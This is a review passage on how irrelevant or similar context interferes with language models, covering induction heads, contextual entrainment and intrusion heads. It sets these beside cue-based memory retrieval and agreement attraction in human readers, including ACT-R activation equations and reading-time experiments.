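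The effect was larger when copying was the task. Bajaj and colleagues showed models ten examples of a 14-letter list followed by an exact repeat. The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct next letter 98% of the time. Removing the top 50 induction heads lowered this to 28%, but removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 90%.

The experiments above had one match at a time. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) repeated one token up to 40 times, with a different token after it each time, and then showed it once more. All seven models favoured the tokens that had followed it. Mistral favoured those near the end of the context (a recency effect), and Falcon-Mamba those near the beginning (a primacy effect). Gemma's preference moved from the middle towards the end as the number of repetitions grew.

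Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, not a transformer. It compresses earlier text into a fixed-size summary and has no attention heads. A preference for early text can therefore arise without attention, which complicates Chattaraj and Raj's explanation.

In a second experiment, the context contained five short sequences, such as B A H and X A M, that shared their middle token. The prompt ended with the first two tokens of one of them, so the right continuation after "X A" was M. The four transformers usually gave the correct token the highest probability, although the endings of the other sequences also became more likely. When the researchers switched off induction heads, the probability often spread further over those wrong endings. So these heads helped the models tell similar passages apart, at least when a second token distinguished them.

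This explains only part of the proactive failures. In Wang and Sun's stream, "visual art" comes before every one of its values, so matching on it turns up several candidates and no reason to prefer the last. That fits the finding that most wrong values came from the right category. However, primacy and recency differ from model to model, whereas all 39 of Chattaraj and Raj's models did worse on the last value, where a recency preference should have helped.

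Removing induction heads often made the preference for recent text stronger, which suggests that the preference comes from something other than these heads. Bajaj and colleagues did not identify its source. They also did not remove heads during a task with updated values, which would be the most direct test.

### Copying without a match

Models also copy when nothing in the context matches. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that any token in the context becomes more likely to appear in the output, even a random one unrelated to the question. They call this contextual entrainment. Meaning still matters somewhat, since false statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

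The same thing happens with whole sentences. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models and found that putting a sentence in the prompt made the models more likely to output it, even if it was false. The effect was weaker in larger models. It depended on 2% to 4% of attention heads, and switching them off reduced the effect without hurting performance.

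Niu and colleagues argued that different kinds of question involve largely different heads. If so, a developer might have to find one set of heads for capitals, another for languages, and so on. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) re-examines that claim with prompts that begin with a true but irrelevant fact of the same type as the one being asked for. For example, mentioning Tokyo earlier in the prompt can make a model more likely to answer "Tokyo" when the correct answer is Beijing.

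In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) separated this kind of copying from induction. In the sequence A B … A, they replaced the first A with another token, which removed the cue for induction but left B in place. In five models, the heads they had selected for copying kept 7% to 26% of their push towards B, while induction heads kept at most 4%. They call the copying that remains "parroting". A single head can do both induction and parroting, and some heads copy a mixture of several words from a sentence.

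### How unrelated text weakens the right answer

Parroting makes wrong words more likely, but unrelated text can also reduce support for the right one. Kukreja and colleagues illustrate this with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is":

| Text placed before it | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
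| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

In this example, a sentence about computer simulations did nearly as much damage to "Berlin" as a false statement about the capital. But a lower logit matters only if the logits of other tokens don't fall with it, because the softmax depends on the differences between them. The right answer's lead over its strongest competitor is therefore a better measure of harm. The averages over many factual questions look less dramatic on that measure:

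| Model | Short prefix: change in the right answer's logit | Short prefix: change in its lead | Paragraph: change in its logit | Paragraph: change in its lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

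The paragraphs were about 100 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text. They worsened the performance of all five models, and in Llama they cut the odds of the right answer relative to its strongest competitor by a factor of about 3.3. The short prefixes reduced performance much less and even improved it in Qwen.

The logit stopped falling after about 50 tokens, so the effect does not accumulate over a long document. Neutral filler did almost no harm in key-value lookup, but in that task the model had to copy a number from its context, whereas here it has to recall the answer from training.

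Poor matching doesn't seem to be the cause. Middle-layer heads that look for an answer in the context put only about 1% of their attention on unrelated text, compared with 19% to 27% on the right answer when the context stated it. The information stored at "Germany" also survived.

Parroting is not the main cause either. When Kukreja and colleagues stopped eight copying heads in each model from attending to an irrelevant prefix, the right answer's logit changed by about 0.1 at most. They therefore searched for "intrusion heads", which attend to the prefix and contribute less to the right answer than they do without the prefix. In Llama, the top 20 intrusion heads included none of the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues had published. The expected overlap by chance is 0.7 heads, so the two lists appear to be unrelated.

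The researchers then split each intrusion head's output into the part from the prefix and the part from everything else, mostly the question. The prefix part promoted words such as "computers" but had almost no effect on the right answer. The right answer lost support almost entirely because the question contributed less to it. In Pythia, for example, these heads' combined support for the right answer fell by 0.66, and none of that drop came from the prefix part.

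The softmax partly explains the loss in GPT-2 XL, because attention to the prefix has to come from other tokens, and the words that specify the relation, such as "capital of", lost attention. But in Llama, the heads' attention share on the prefix rose by 0.09 while the share on the start-of-text marker fell by 0.08, so most of the attention that moved to the prefix had been idle. The largest loss in Llama came from the last token of the question, perhaps because earlier layers had already changed its residual stream.

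### Blocking the intrusion heads

Switching off an intrusion head would also remove its support for the right answer, so Kukreja and colleagues blocked the head's attention from the last token to the added context. The head then copies nothing from that text, and the softmax redistributes the freed attention to the remaining tokens. If a quarter of a head's attention was on the blocked text, the other tokens' contributions grow by a third.

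They chose about ten heads per model, or 1% of the total, using simple factual questions, and left out heads that are important for retrieving useful information. They then tested the same heads on four harder tasks with distracting text. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each repair recovered:

| Task | Distracting text | About ten heads blocked | Top 20 heads blocked | Oracle repair |
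|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC (maths) | Irrelevant quantities | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC (maths) | One irrelevant sentence | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | Wikipedia paragraphs that don't help | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | Irrelevant abstracts | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

On GSM-IC, for example, an irrelevant sentence cut Mistral's accuracy from 66% to 38%, and blocking the ten heads raised it to 51%. Blocking the top 20 recovered less, probably because the model also needs some of those heads to retrieve useful text. The PubMedQA figure is less certain than it looks, because blocking ten heads recovered only 45% of the loss in the conditions where the researchers tried all three repairs.

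The oracle repair runs the model a second time without the distracting text, then copies the last token's residual stream from that clean run into the distracted one. This is impossible in normal use because it requires knowing which text to leave out. The average recovery of 97.6% is also less impressive than it sounds, because in three of the four models the researchers replaced the stream at layer 30 of 32. By that point the stream largely determines the next token, so the repair comes close to copying in the clean run's answer.

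Blocking the ten heads needs no second run, but it has a similar weakness. Someone has to mark which part of the input is context, and the method blocks the heads from useful and useless context alike. When factual questions came with both a helpful sentence and an irrelevant one, blocking a set of intrusion heads from all the context made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Kukreja and colleagues did not test text written by an attacker, who could make it look relevant.

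## How does interference arise when people read?

People experience interference too, even within a single sentence. In "The dog running around the park without his collar yesterday finally stopped barking", the reader has to connect "stopped" to "the dog", ten words earlier. Experiments suggest that people can keep only one to three items in the focus of attention, so by the time they reach the verb, they probably no longer have the dog in focus and must retrieve it from memory. Lewis and Vasishth use this example in *An Activation-Based Model of Sentence Processing as Skilled Memory Retrieval* (2005) and add that any new connection between words, near or far apart, requires some memory of what came before.

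### Retrieval by content

Cue-based retrieval theories hold that readers find an earlier word by its content rather than by searching back through the sentence word by word. In "the resident who was living near the dangerous neighbor was complaining", an example from Engelmann, Jäger and Vasishth (2019), *The Effect of Prominence and Cue Association on Retrieval Processes*, "was complaining" needs a living being that is the subject of its own clause. The reader uses these two properties as cues and compares them with everything in memory at once. Wagers, Lau and Phillips (2009), in *Agreement attraction in comprehension*, liken this to typing keywords into a search engine, which may also return pages that match only some of them.

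The neighbor is such a partial match, because a neighbor is a living being but is not the subject here. Psychologists call a cue overloaded when it fits more than one item, and this overload should make retrieval slower and less accurate.

According to Lewis, Vasishth and Van Dyke (2006), readers can rapidly retrieve items but not the order in which they came. This may be why a sentence like "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit ran away" is hard to understand. Readers meet all three subjects before any verb, and little except their order shows which verb belongs to which animal.

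### The activation equations

Lewis and Vasishth turned the theory into a computer model, using a general framework for simulating human cognition called ACT-R. Every word or phrase in memory has an activation, and the reader retrieves the item whose activation is highest at that moment:

activation = base level + (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + …) + noise

The base level reflects how recently and how often the reader has used the item. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the times in seconds since each use, then:

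base level = ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + …)

One second after a reader first uses an item, its base level is 0. By four seconds after that use, the level has fallen to −0.69, but each new retrieval raises it again.

The terms in brackets come from the cues. Each cue has a weight, W, and the weights add up to 1, so two equally important cues have weights of 0.5. S is the strength of the association between a cue and an item that matches it:

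S = 1.5 − ln(number of items that match the cue)

Finally, activation determines how long retrieval takes:

retrieval time = 0.14 × exp(−activation) seconds

Suppose a verb supplies two cues, "subject" and "plural", and the right noun matches both. Only that noun is a subject, but other nouns may be plural. With a base level of 0 and no noise, the equations give:

| Items that match "plural" | Association with "plural" | Activation of the right noun | Retrieval time |
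|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 31 ms |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.15 | 44 ms |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 54 ms |
| 5 | −0.11 | 0.70 | 70 ms |

When a second plural noun appears, the association falls by ln 2, or 0.69. The cue has a weight of only 0.5, so activation falls by half as much, 0.35, and retrieval takes 1.41 times as long. If "plural" were the only cue, retrieval time would double. The last row shows an odd result of the equation, which is that once five items share a cue, the association is negative and a noun that matches the cue is slightly harder to retrieve than if it didn't match.

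Lewis and Vasishth took nearly all the numbers in these equations from earlier work with ACT-R. They adjusted only the scaling factor, 0.14, and used the same value throughout. With these settings, the model explained 76% to 91% of the variance in five sets of reading times.

### When a distractor slows reading and when it speeds it up

A distractor in a sentence can have opposite effects, depending on whether the right noun matches all the cues. Fujita (2024), in *Memory Retrieval in Online Sentence Parsing*, illustrates this with four versions of one sentence:

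| Sentence beginning | Cues that "sister(s)" matches | Cues that "girl(s)" matches | Predicted effect of the distractor's match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sisters of the girl were | subject, plural | none | (comparison) |
| The sisters of the girls were | subject, plural | plural | slower |
| The sister of the girl were | subject | none | (comparison) |
| The sister of the girls were | subject | plural | faster |

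The second sentence is grammatical, but "sisters" and "girls" share the plural cue, so retrieval slows down. This is inhibitory interference.

The last two sentences are ungrammatical because "were" needs a plural subject. In "The sister of the girls were", "the sister" matches the subject cue and "the girls" matches the plural cue. Since no cue matches both nouns, their activations are about equal, and because of noise the reader retrieves the wrong noun, "the girls", about half the time.

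This makes reading faster on average because the two nouns race to be retrieved. Engelmann and colleagues give an example in which one retrieval takes 400 ms on average and the other 420 ms, each with a standard deviation of 75 ms. If the faster one wins every time, the average winning time is about 367 ms, less than either average. If the second retrieval takes 520 ms on average, it rarely wins, and the average winning time is about 393 ms. Psychologists call the speed-up facilitatory interference, although it doesn't help comprehension, because the noun retrieved is often the wrong one.

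### Errors that readers miss

A familiar case is agreement attraction, in which a verb agrees with a nearby noun instead of its subject. Wagers and colleagues quote Ronald Reagan in 1982: "The sheer weight of all these figures make them harder to understand." In experiments where people complete phrases, they wrongly use a plural verb about 13% of the time after phrases like "The key to the cabinets", but wrongly use a singular verb only about 3% of the time after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet".

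Wagers and colleagues studied the same error in readers. In most of their experiments, people pressed a key to reveal each word, and the computer recorded how long they spent on it. In another, people saw each sentence at a fixed speed and then judged whether it was acceptable. The table gives the results for sentences like these, with reading times for the word after the verb:

| Experiment | key to the cabinet were | key to the cabinets were | key to the cabinet was | key to the cabinets was |
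|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb before the verb (44 readers) | 365 ms | 333 ms | 313 ms | 321 ms |
| No adverb (56 readers) | 416 ms | 358 ms | 314 ms | 321 ms |
| Judged acceptable (16 readers) | 25% | 55% | 93% | 91% |

A plural distractor made the error much less disruptive and more than doubled the rate at which readers accepted it. In the correct sentences, the distractor had no reliable effect on either measure.

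This difference is evidence against an older explanation, in which the plural feature of "cabinets" spreads through the phrase and readers store the whole subject as plural. If that happened, "was" should look wrong about as often as "were" looks right. Some earlier studies did find that a plural distractor slowed the reading of correct sentences. Wagers and colleagues think those studies may have measured the extra time it takes to read a plural noun, because readers in their own experiments slowed down at the noun, before they had seen the verb.

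A distractor can interfere even when it isn't between the subject and the verb. In sentences like "The drivers who the runner wave to each morning", the distractor is "drivers", and the subject, "runner", is right next to the verb. In one experiment, the wrong verb slowed readers by 62 ms when the distractor was the singular "driver", but by only 10 ms when it was "drivers". A second experiment with the same sentences found a weaker effect.

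Wagers and colleagues offer two explanations based on retrieval. Readers may search memory for the subject at every verb, but almost always retrieve a noun that matches every cue over one that matches only some. Or they may predict the verb's number from the subject and search memory only when the verb contradicts the prediction. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. Either would explain why correct sentences were unaffected. The activation model doesn't explain this, because it predicts slower reading whenever a distractor shares a cue with the subject.

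### Words held in memory outside the sentence

If readers search everything in memory, words from outside the sentence should interfere as well. Van Dyke and McElree (2006) asked people to remember a short list, such as "key, pen, earring", and then read a sentence that began "It was the button that the maid who returned from vacation spotted". Keys, pens and earrings can all be spotted. In another version the verb was "sewed", which fits only the button. Sekerina, Campanelli and Van Dyke (2016), in *Using the Visual World Paradigm to Study Retrieval Interference*, give the reading times at the verb:

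| Condition | "spotted" | "sewed" |
|---|---|---|
| With the list | 578 ms | 540 ms |
| Without the list | 564 ms | 567 ms |

The list and the button are the same in both versions, so any damage to the stored words should be the same too. The extra 38 ms at "spotted" therefore suggests a problem with retrieval.

The statistics are less convincing. The study had 56 readers, according to *A cross-linguistic investigation of similarity-based interference and depth of processing* by Mertzen, Dillon and colleagues. The effect was significant in separate tests across readers (p < 0.04) and across sentences (p < 0.02), but not in a test that allowed for variation in both readers and sentences (p = 0.13).

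Mertzen and colleagues repeated the experiment with eye-tracking. Their 65 English readers showed the expected effect only when the comprehension questions were simple, although the researchers had expected simple questions to weaken it. The 120 German readers showed the opposite effect in the same condition. In *Crosslinguistic evidence against interference from extra-sentential distractors*, Mertzen, Laurinavichyute and colleagues (2024) then reported three eye-tracking studies, in English, German and Russian, and a repeat of the original key-press experiment. The combined results favoured no interference from outside the sentence. The researchers suggest that readers search only the current linguistic context.

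Sekerina and colleagues found some interference in spoken sentences. Their 24 listeners saw pictures of the objects, and competing objects affected where the listeners looked as soon as they heard the verb. However, this immediate effect appeared only on trials where listeners later answered the question wrongly, and only when the pictures stayed on the screen, so that the competing objects were in view as well as in memory.

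Distractors inside the sentence have a more dependable effect. *Syntactic and semantic interference in sentence comprehension*, another eye-tracking study in English and German, used sentences with phrases such as "the attorney whose secretary had forgotten that the visitor was important frequently complained". The study varied whether the distractor was a person ("visitor") or a thing ("meeting"), and whether it was a subject. English readers slowed down at "complained" when the distractor was a person or a subject. German readers slowed down at the verb only when the distractor was a subject, and whether it was a person affected their reading slightly later. German marks grammatical roles more fully than English, which may lead its readers to rely on grammar first.

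### Where the predictions failed

Jäger, Engelmann and Vasishth (2017), in *Similarity-based interference in sentence comprehension*, combined the published reading experiments in a meta-analysis. It covered 77 comparisons, including some with reflexives ("himself") and reciprocals ("each other"), for which the reader has to find the person or people that the word refers to. The activation model predicts that a matching distractor will slow reading if the right noun fits every cue and speed it up if the right noun fits only some. The results agreed with only part of this:

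| What the reader must connect | Right noun fits every cue | Right noun fits only some cues |
|---|---|---|
| Verb and subject, with cues other than agreement | slower, as predicted | no data |
| Verb and subject, with agreement | no clear effect | faster, as predicted |
| Reflexive or reciprocal and its noun | no clear effect | slower, contrary to prediction |

The estimated speed-up for agreement errors was 22 ms, with a 95% credible interval of 9 to 36 ms. Given the data and the statistical assumptions, the true speed-up has a 95% probability of lying in that range.

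Engelmann and colleagues simulated 10,980 combinations of the model's settings. Distractors always slowed reading in the first situation and sped it up in the second, so different settings would not have corrected the model's predictions.

They therefore changed the model in two ways. First, a prominent distractor, such as a subject or the topic of the conversation, now starts with a higher base level. If it is prominent enough, it often wins the race quickly, so reading can speed up even in correct sentences. Second, a single cue can be associated with several features to different degrees, so two nouns that seem to match different cues can share one, which slows retrieval.

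The revised model fits the meta-analysis better. But it can predict slower or faster reading in more situations, so it is easier to fit to any set of results. Engelmann and colleagues acknowledge that most of the experiments were too small to show which version is right.

### Larger experiments

Some of the apparent failures may come from small samples. In a 2013 experiment, Dillon and colleagues had 40 people read ungrammatical sentences about a bodybuilder who had worked with "the personal trainers" and then "were competitive" or "injured themselves". They found facilitatory interference for verbs but not for reflexives, and concluded that readers use only grammatical structure, not number, to find the noun that a reflexive refers to.

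In *Interference patterns in subject-verb agreement and reflexives revisited*, Jäger, Mertzen and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with the same 48 sets of sentences and analysed the eye movements of 181 readers. The difference between verbs and reflexives disappeared, as the matching distractor made incorrect sentences faster to read by similar amounts in both cases. The estimated difference was 1 ms, with an interval from −17 to 18 ms.

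With verbs and reflexives combined, the 95% ranges were:

| Sentences | Model's prediction | Measured effect of a matching distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 to 56 ms slower | between 9 ms faster and 28 ms slower |
| Incorrect | 3 to 67 ms faster | 5 to 41 ms faster |

The result for incorrect sentences falls within the predicted range, but that range is so wide that this is not a demanding test. The result for correct sentences is compatible with a small slowdown or none.

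Even this experiment may have been too small. Before running it, Jäger and colleagues calculated that the chance of detecting a speed-up of the predicted size for reflexives was 13% with 40 readers and 42% with 184. Earlier failures to find interference in reflexives are therefore weak evidence that it doesn't occur. Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. In the new analysis of the 2013 data, the speed-up for verbs was 60 ms, nearly three times the meta-analysis estimate.

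Fujita ran two experiments with 640 people each, on sentences such as "John said that the girls recently all walked back home", where the reader has to connect "all" to "the girls". Distractors interfered in incorrect sentences wherever they appeared, but there was still no clear evidence that they interfered in correct ones. With this many participants, a small sample is less likely to explain why no slowdown was found in correct sentences.

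One possible reason is that readers multiply the evidence from different cues instead of adding it. In Fujita's illustration, a matching cue counts as 0.99 and a mismatching cue as 0.01. A subject that matches two cues then scores 0.98, while a distractor that matches one scores about 0.01, so the reader picks the subject 99% of the time. If the distractor matches neither cue, the reader picks the subject more than 99.9% of the time, but this increase is too small to noticeably affect reading times.

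In an incorrect sentence where each noun matches one cue, the scores are equal, and the reader picks the wrong noun half the time. But Fujita points out that neither noun fits completely, so the reader should notice a problem whichever noun they pick, and stop to look again. Multiplication alone therefore explains why correct sentences are unaffected, but not why a distractor makes errors easier to miss. Fujita proposes a model that weights grammatical structure heavily and adds a second stage, in which readers revise their first choice if it doesn't fit. This model reproduced the results of both experiments, though Fujita already knew those results when designing it.

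### Damage in storage

In all these accounts, the stored words are intact and the difficulty arises when the reader tries to retrieve them. In a rival account, called encoding interference, similar items damage each other in memory. When two items share a feature, such as being masculine, they compete for it and one sometimes loses it. The weakened item is then harder to retrieve, whatever cues the reader uses.

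These accounts are hard to tell apart because they can make the same predictions. Suppose readers of "The surgeon who treated Jonathan had pricked himself" assume the surgeon is a man. Replacing Jonathan with Jennifer should make the sentence easier to read on either account, because the surgeon and Jennifer don't share the masculine cue or a stored gender feature. If the sentence ends in "herself" instead, Jennifer should again make reading faster, on the retrieval account because she matches the feminine cue and joins the race to be retrieved, and on the storage account because she doesn't damage the memory of the surgeon.

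Jäger, Benz and colleagues (2015), in *Teasing apart retrieval and encoding interference in the processing of anaphors*, looked for cases where the predictions of retrieval and encoding interference differ. The German reflexive "sich" can mean "himself" or "herself", so it gives no cue about gender. If two nouns of the same gender still make it harder to process, they must have interfered with each other in storage. Three experiments, on German reflexives and Swedish possessives, found no sign of this. Interference effects are usually small, so the experiments may have missed it.

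Other evidence seemed to favour storage. Gordon and colleagues found that people read "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain" more slowly than the same sentence with "Sophie" in place of "the barber". The verbs' cues fit Sophie as well as they fit the barber, so the slowdown appears to come from the similarity of the two nouns rather than from the cues. Van Dyke and McElree objected that readers slowed down only at the verb, when they had to retrieve a noun, whereas damage in storage should already have slowed them at the second noun.

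Van Dyke and McElree's experiment was the most direct evidence that interference arises during retrieval, because it changed the retrieval cues and kept the stored words the same. Because it failed to replicate, the storage account is more plausible than it seemed in 2006. Agreement errors are harder to explain with that account. If "key" sometimes lost its singular feature to another singular noun, readers should be more likely to accept "The key to the cabinet were" than "The key to the cabinets were", but they accepted the first sentence less than half as often as the second.

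The two kinds of interference can also occur together. In the study with the attorney and the visitor, English and German readers slowed down before they reached the verb and its cues. Damage to the stored nouns could explain this, but so could the effort of predicting the verb.

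## Do language models show the interference seen in human readers?

Attention heads also find earlier words by their content, and several researchers have proposed that the heads work much like human memory. In Ryu and Lewis's *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models* (2021), a head's query corresponds to retrieval cues, the keys to the features of items in memory, and the values to the items themselves. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) points to the same parallel. If the parallel holds, experiments on readers could help predict which planted passages will mislead a language model.

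### The softmax as a choice rule

In the activation model, the reader retrieves whichever item has the highest activation after random noise. If the noise follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, then:

probability of retrieving item j = exp(Aⱼ/s) / [exp(A₁/s) + exp(A₂/s) + … + exp(Aₙ/s)]

Here A is an item's activation before the noise, and s is the size of the noise. The formula is the softmax again, and it closely approximates the slightly different curve that the activation model uses.

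Readers and attention heads differ in what they retrieve, though. With a margin of 1 and s at 1, a reader retrieves the right noun 73% of the time and the wrong one 27%. An attention head with the same margin always returns a blend of 73% of one value and 27% of the other.

Overloaded cues have similar effects in both systems. If n items match a verb's only cue equally well, the activation equations multiply retrieval time by n. In an attention head, each item's score stays the same, but its share of the attention falls to 1/n.

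The softmax also combines cues as Fujita proposed readers do. Each matching cue can add to the score between a query and a key, and the exponential turns this sum into a product. Fujita's illustration, with 0.99 for a match and 0.01 for a mismatch, corresponds to adding ln 99, or about 4.6, per matching cue. A head with cues this separate would therefore show strong interference in incorrect sentences and almost none in correct ones, as people do.

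### Surprisal and attention entropy

To compare models with readers, researchers need a measure that stands in for reading time. The usual one is surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the text before it:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | earlier text)

Surprisal is measured in bits, and a word with one more bit of surprisal is half as probable. In the earlier example, "all" had a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", so its surprisal is 1.2 bits. People tend to spend longer on words with higher surprisal.

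Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention over earlier words. Researchers usually leave out the current word and rescale the other shares to add up to 1. If those shares are a₁, a₂ and so on:

attention entropy = −(a₁ log₂ a₁ + a₂ log₂ a₂ + …)

The entropy is 0 if one word gets all the attention, 1 bit if two words get half each, and 2 bits if four words get a quarter each. In the example about the chicken and the road, the rescaled shares are 0.73 and 0.27, which gives 0.84 bits.

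High entropy is an imperfect sign of interference. A head that attends only to the wrong noun has an entropy of 0, just like one that attends only to the right noun. A head may also spread its attention because it needs information from many words. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) takes this second point from a later article by Ryu and Lewis, *Memory for Prediction* (2025).

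### Agreement errors in GPT-2

Ryu and Lewis tested GPT-2 on sentences from earlier reading experiments and examined an attention head that tends to attend from a verb to its subject. When a distractor matched the verb in number, the head spread its attention more widely, whether or not the sentence was grammatical. The matching distractor changed surprisal only in ungrammatical sentences, where it made the incorrect verb less surprising. The attention results fit the activation model's predictions, but the surprisal results fit human behavior. They found no effect on attention for reflexives such as "himself".

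Ryu and Lewis (2022), in the conference talk *Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval*, argue that GPT-2 can't have learned the error entirely from people who make it in writing. In a preliminary count of such errors, a matching distractor was present about twice as often as a non-matching one. Doubling a probability lowers surprisal by 1 bit, but GPT-2's surprisal fell by about 3 bits.

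However, the count as they describe it does not adjust for how common each kind of phrase is. If people wrote phrases like "the key to the cabinet" four times as often as phrases like "the key to the cabinets", the error would be eight times as likely after the plural distractor, a difference of 3 bits.

The talk also covers ordinary stories, where attention entropy across all heads at one word helped predict how long people spent on the next word, even after Ryu and Lewis controlled for surprisal. They leave it to future work to test whether changing the attention would change surprisal.

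Language models can make human-like agreement errors even without attention heads, which is another reason not to credit attention too quickly. In *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All Agreement Attraction Effects*, Arehalli and Linzen (2020) simulated six human experiments with LSTMs, an older type of network that has no attention heads. The LSTMs reproduced the critical result in three of the six.

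### One head instead of 144

The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, so a researcher looking for one that behaves like human memory has many chances to find it. In *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference in Human Sentence Processing*, Timkey and Linzen (2023) avoided this problem by building a network with a single head. The network carries a summary of the text from word to word, and at each word the head retrieves a mixture of earlier material. They trained 15 copies on about 103 million words and symbols of Wikipedia text, and also trained ten of them to label the words' grammatical roles.

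They then used sentences from an experiment that tested meaning as well as agreement. People find "The drawer with the knife cut the bread" more plausible than "The drawer with the handle cut the bread", presumably because a knife matches the cue "can cut". Measures from the single head reproduced both kinds of interference. The researchers did not have to specify any cues, because the network learned them by predicting words. This shows that attention can behave like human retrieval, but it does not show that attention in a large transformer does.

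The comparison also depends on whether the items in memory are tokens or phrases. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2025) compares a standard transformer, which attends to tokens, with one that replaces each completed phrase with a single item. The researchers added each model's attention entropy to a statistical model of 180 people's reading times that already included surprisal, word length and word frequency. Entropy over phrases improved the log-likelihood by 96.3, compared with 35.2 for entropy over tokens. Each also improved the predictions when the other was already included, so the researchers suggest that people store both phrases and word sequences.

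The effects were small. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy was associated with an extra 2.9 ms of reading time per word for the phrase model and 1.8 ms for the standard one, compared with an average of 335 ms per word. The phrase model was also given the correct structure of every sentence, which readers have to work out, although structures predicted by a parser gave similar results.

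### Where models and people diverge

The strongest evidence against a parallel between language models and human readers is in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026), which tested 11 transformers with 124 million to 4 billion parameters on sentences from Wagers and colleagues' reading experiments. In one set of sentences, the distractor was in a prepositional phrase, as in "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed". In the other, it came before a relative clause, as in "The marines who the officer want to promote".

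The table shows how surprisal at the verb changed when the distractor differed in number from the subject. "Easier" means lower surprisal for models and faster reading for people.

| Subject and verb | People | Models, prepositional phrase | Models, relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, correct verb | no reliable effect | almost no effect | varied in both directions |
| Singular subject, wrong verb | easier | 2.4 bits easier | easier in most models |
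| Plural subject, correct verb | no reliable effect | almost no effect | 0.8 bits easier |
| Plural subject, wrong verb | no reliable effect | 0.4 bits easier | easier in most models |

With prepositional phrases, all 11 models showed the main human effect. A decrease of 2.4 bits makes the wrong verb about five times as probable. On average, the correct verb was still about 30 times as probable as the wrong one, so the distractor weakened the models' preference without reversing it. Nine models also showed the small effect in the bottom row. This effect occurs when people speak, but researchers have rarely looked for it in readers.

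No model reproduced the full human pattern with relative clauses, and results varied between models. The three XGLM models did not show the main effect. Larger models did no better, and the two Gemma-3 models were among the least human-like. Von der Malsburg and Padó conclude that transformers as a class don't explain how people process these sentences. Generalising from GPT-2 alone is also risky, because the GPT models were closer to people than most.

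One of these failures is weaker evidence against the retrieval account than it seems. Ten models processed "want" more easily in "The marine who the officers want" than in "The marines who the officers want". The activation model predicts this, because "marines" shares the plural cue with "officers" and should interfere with retrieving the subject. Von der Malsburg and Padó, however, consider the direction impossible to explain, because a singular distractor should, if anything, make a plural verb look wrong. If the activation model's explanation is right, these models show a kind of interference that the theory predicts and people mostly lack. Meaning could also be responsible, since several officers might more plausibly want to promote one marine than several.

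### Words that look alike and stories that don't add up

If interference depends on matching cues, a noun should interfere more when its form could belong to a subject. In German, for example, "die Demonstrationen" can be a subject or an object, while "den Demonstrationen" can't be a subject. Linguists call such shared forms syncretism. Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, tested whether it affects models as it affects people. The last two columns show how much a plural distractor changed the surprisal of a wrong plural verb:

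| Language | More errors in people when the form is shared? | Shared form | Distinct form |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | −2.01 bits | −0.54 bits |
| German | yes | −0.60 bits | −0.66 bits |
| Russian | yes | −0.54 bits | −0.04 bits |
| Turkish | no | −0.59 bits | −0.69 bits |

The models matched people clearly in English and partly in Russian. In German they showed ordinary agreement attraction but hardly any difference between the two forms. The Turkish result agrees with the human one but is weak evidence, because its margins of error are larger than the effects. Even the English result has another possible explanation, because the two nouns also differed in grammatical position. The shared form was "gardens" in "the statue in the elf's gardens", and the distinct form was "elves'" in "the statue in the elves' garden".

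Singular nouns that look like plural subjects also mislead Russian readers more than real plurals do, but the models didn't reproduce this error. Turk and Neu suggest that models rely more on the rest of the sentence and less on superficial resemblance. Attention entropy was a weaker guide than surprisal throughout, and it came from separate models, so the study can't show that changes in attention caused the changes in surprisal.

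Interference can extend across sentences too. Takmaz and colleagues gave ten models short Dutch stories that ended with a word such as "again". In one, Megan ate a pear but did not eat an apple, and the next morning she "again" ate an apple. Readers sometimes miss the contradiction, which psychologists call a coherence illusion. For GEITje, a Dutch model with 7 billion parameters, the average results for 36 sets of stories were as follows:

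| What Megan ate | What she did not eat | Surprisal of "an apple" after "again" |
|---|---|---|
| apple | apple | 3.6 bits |
| apple | pear | 4.7 bits |
| pear | apple | 8.5 bits |
| pear | pear | 17.4 bits |

The last two stories are equally incoherent, but the matching distractor made "an apple" more than 400 times as probable in one as in the other. The other models showed the same order, and surprisal predicted how long people looked at the words.

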